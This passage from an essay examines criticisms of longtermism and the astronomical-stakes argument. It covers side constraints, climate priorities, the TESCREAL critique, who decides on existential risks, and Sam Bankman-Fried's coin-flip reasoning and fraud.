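Häggström's own answer is that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. Philosophers call such limits side constraints. They restrict what we may do to people in pursuit of any goal, including a very good one. A person who accepts them can agree that extinction would be astronomically bad and still refuse to bomb Germany. (Häggström has complained, in *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*, that Torres cites him in a way that suggests he shares Torres's opposition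 to longtermism.)

Many philosophers think that the constraint against killing innocent people gives way when enough is at stake, so astronomical numbers can override it. Suppose a president could remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by an attack that kills all 82 million Germans, and that killing innocent people is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 times as many. The attack would then have to save 82 billion lives in expectation. If there could be 10^16 future lives, it saves only ten billion, so the constraint holds. If there could be 10^52, it saves 10^46, more than any plausible threshold would require. Only an absolute constraint would still protect the Germans, but absolute constraints are hard to apply to actions that merely risk killing someone, since even building a road will probably lead to an innocent person's death eventually.

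Greaves and MacAskill's claim that prohibitions lose most of their force when the stakes are high is therefore risky as a general principle. It is much less risky when applied to the choices they mainly discuss, because a donor who funds AI safety instead of malaria nets violates nobody's rights.

Another reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Since we may be wrong about the total view, we shouldn't do something that most other moral theories condemn. But if we multiply each theory's stakes by our credence in it, the total view would still outweigh the others because its stakes are so much larger. The reply works better with Bostrom's "moral parliament", where delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credibility and bargain with each other. Delegates who care most about rights could give way on how to spend charitable donations in return for a firm ban on mass killing.

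Bostrom's 2013 paper limits Maxipok to cases where we act out of an impersonal concern for humankind. But it doesn't say how much weight our other moral ends should get, or whether they could ever outweigh 10^52 lives.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warned more clearly that calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never right in practice, and that doing harm may be wrong even when it leads to the best outcome. The practical warning is probably more useful to a president, because intelligence agencies make mistakes, and an agency that reported every one-in-a-million threat would give the president a reason to destroy one country after another.

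### Present suffering and disasters we could recover from

The argument leads people to care less about other problems much more often than it leads them to attack anyone. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom called a collapse of civilization that humanity could recover from "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". If 10^16 future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth more than preventing a disaster that will certainly kill seven billion people but leave enough survivors to rebuild.

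Peter Singer, whose arguments for helping the global poor inspired many effective altruists, warned in a 2021 column that focusing on extinction can make today's problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that helps humanity survive. He compared this with the atrocities that later regimes committed in the name of Marx's vision of the future. He didn't accuse any longtermist of wanting atrocities, but pointed out that Marx hadn't expected regimes to commit them in his name.

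Climate change is the critics' main example. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, as saying that climate change won't be an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* objects that the word "long-termist" has been taken over by people who don't take climate breakdown seriously, even though most of the world's ice will have melted within 1,000 years on our current path.

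*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an online reply to Torres, points out that Torres left out Bostrom's next sentence, which suggests that perhaps we should view a collapse of civilization and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". It also separates whether longtermists care about climate change from whether they call it an existential risk. Calling one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't imply that murder is acceptable. Longtermists have helped raise millions of dollars for climate charities, but they direct less money there partly because climate change already gets far more funding than AI safety or biosecurity.

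Torres did quote unfairly, but the critics' main concern is where the money goes. A donor can consider two disasters unimaginably bad and still spend everything on preventing one of them.

Longtermists also have their own reasons to worry about disasters that most people would survive. Extreme warming, for example, might lead to war between great powers or make it harder for civilization to recover from a collapse. But by this reasoning, the victims matter mostly because of what their suffering might lead to. In an uncomfortable example from his thesis, Beckstead thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative.

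Torres cites Beckstead's suggestion that saving a life in a rich country may benefit the long-term future more than saving one in a poor country as an example of support for white supremacy. People replying to Torres note that Beckstead valued the lives equally in themselves and was donating to charities in poor countries while writing the thesis. One commenter also thinks saving lives in poor countries is more likely to have the greater long-term benefit, since birth rates are higher there and a larger population should speed up growth in the long run.

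Saving a life also costs much more in some places than in others. If it costs $4,000 to save a life with malaria nets and $7 million to save an American, the American's life would have to matter 1,750 times as much for saving it to be the better use of money. This difference in cost resolves the worry about where donors should give, but not the more basic worry about making the value of saving someone depend so heavily on their economic output.

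Singer recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He argued that lifting people out of poverty and educating them is good whether or not we live at a turning point in history. AI safety also fits this advice if the danger is anywhere near Ord's 10% estimate, since AI would then threaten everyone alive. Projects such as underground refuges fit it much less well, because they would mostly benefit the survivors' descendants.

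Some longtermists also no longer think existential risk should be the only priority. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that Maxipok can lead to harmful decisions because we can influence the long-term future in many other ways. Their argument supports working on a wider range of long-term causes, but it doesn't give present suffering any more weight.

### Does the argument carry an ideology with it?

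In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform everything), cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe), rationalism (the outlook of the community around the website LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres call these movements "direct descendants of first-wave eugenics", as New Humanist reports, and say that many of the same people founded or shaped them.

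In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that transhumanism, longtermism and related ideas have roots in eugenics. Part of their evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the race is already harming people who have little say in it. They also object that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and they would prefer developers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

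Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticizes a broader faith among technology billionaires that technology will solve every problem, allow endless growth and let us transcend our limits, including death. Becker is right that space can't sustain endless growth. If humanity's energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,000 years and that of all 10^20 reachable stars in about 2,600. By then, no ship could have travelled more than 2,600 light years, a small fraction of the Milky Way's width. The astronomical-stakes argument doesn't need endless growth, however, since Bostrom's estimates already assume a finite amount of energy.

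Philosophers sometimes use "ideology" for beliefs that help keep an unfair society in place, whether or not the people who hold them intend this. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traces longtermism to effective altruism's utilitarian style of philanthropy. Torres thinks longtermism appeals to the wealthy because it excuses them from worrying about poverty and lets them believe they are morally better for it. This may well explain some of its popularity in Silicon Valley.

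A belief's origins or popularity can't show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, but that doesn't make correlations unreliable. Sagan and Parfit also came before the Extropians, which is a difficulty for this charge as it is for the Antwerp study's.

The label also groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Marc Andreessen wants to speed up AI and listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers the enemy. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the concept can help outsiders understand the origins of certain conversations, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. An employee of Bostrom's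 former institute makes a related complaint in *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, and thinks Torres greatly overstates longtermism's influence.

Belfield points to Toby Ord's version as one that leaves the goal open. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to do with its future. Proponents want to postpone major enhancement and most space settlement until the reflection is over.

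The history is still useful for finding assumptions that people outside these movements would question, such as the belief that digital minds can live good lives. But someone with good reasons to reject that belief can refute the highest population estimates without mentioning Huxley or Galton.

### Who gets to decide?

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group has been defining humanity's potential and deciding which risks to it are acceptable. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and describe it as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They want researchers to involve the public in decisions about risk. They also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to discourage them from publishing, partly for fear that funders would withdraw support.

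Differences in wealth could make the group's judgement worse. Drezner, in *Thinking About Thinking About Existential*, suggests that plutocrats are free to think about far-future risks because they can absorb near-term shocks without much trouble. A billionaire with a private bunker has less to fear from a flood or a food shortage than most people do, though the bunker would not protect him from an AI that killed everyone.

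In a comment on Belfield's reply, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was distressed by Torres's accusations of white supremacy but agreed with part of the political criticism. The field began at elite British universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the co-director thought that a community whose members had such similar backgrounds would miss important values and lack legitimacy when it tried to carry out its plans.

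Advocates can reply that future people have no vote. Belfield compares them to groups who suffer under unjust power structures, because people alive today can impose burdens on them that they can do nothing about. This is a good reason to give their interests some protection, but it doesn't give longtermists special authority to speak for them, since people who care about future generations can disagree completely about what those generations would want.

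Leaving things as they are is also a gamble, because AI companies already take risks on everyone's behalf. Häggström's demand for informed consent to superintelligence applies to them more than to the researchers who study the danger. New Humanist remarks that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which it links to these movements, have conveniently concluded that AI will be safest if they build it themselves. Shulman and Thornley propose a more democratic course, in which governments spend no more on preventing catastrophes than voters would accept.

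### Bankman-Fried's coin flips

Sam Bankman-Fried is the person critics most often cite as a warning. According to New Humanist, MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and persuaded him to earn a lot of money and donate it. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, built a fortune that peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion, and supported longtermist projects through the FTX Future Fund.

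In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth, by creating another one elsewhere, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the second Earth was really as valuable as the first. He was also willing to keep playing. Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. The expected value does rise with every round:

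| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round succeeds | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1 in 400 trillion | 10^15 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1 in 2 × 10^29 | 10^30 | 7.2 |

Most people who make the astronomical-stakes argument use it to oppose gambles with human survival. It supports this gamble only because the prize doubles everything, including the long future that each Earth might have. If winning only doubled the present population and losing caused human extinction, the same arithmetic would rule out even one round.

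Bankman-Fried had applied similar reasoning to money. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, you would stake only 2% of your money on an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. In 2020, he argued online that he should take bigger risks than such rules allow, because extra money for good causes does nearly as much good when the total is already large. This claim is doubtful even for a longtermist. When he was at his richest, few organizations worked on AI safety, and a second ten billion dollars would probably have done them less good than the first.

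FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of its customers' money to repay his trading firm's debts, make investments and fund political donations. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

There is some evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy influenced what he did. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought the only rule that mattered was to produce the most utility. She also recalled him saying he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if winning made it more than twice as good. The judge cited the coin flip remark at sentencing and concluded that he had weighed the chance of getting caught against what he stood to gain. Ellison's testimony calls for some caution because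 she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, but it fits what he had said in public.

Ellison's account doesn't show that Bankman-Fried took customers' money for the sake of future generations. She described a general attitude to rules and risk, which he could also have applied to animal welfare, his first cause, or to his own ambitions. In messages to a Vox reporter after the collapse, he seemed to agree that his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, though he later said he had meant something narrower. Many financiers have misused customers' money without any theory about the far future, and we can't know whether he would have behaved better if he had never encountered expected-value reasoning.
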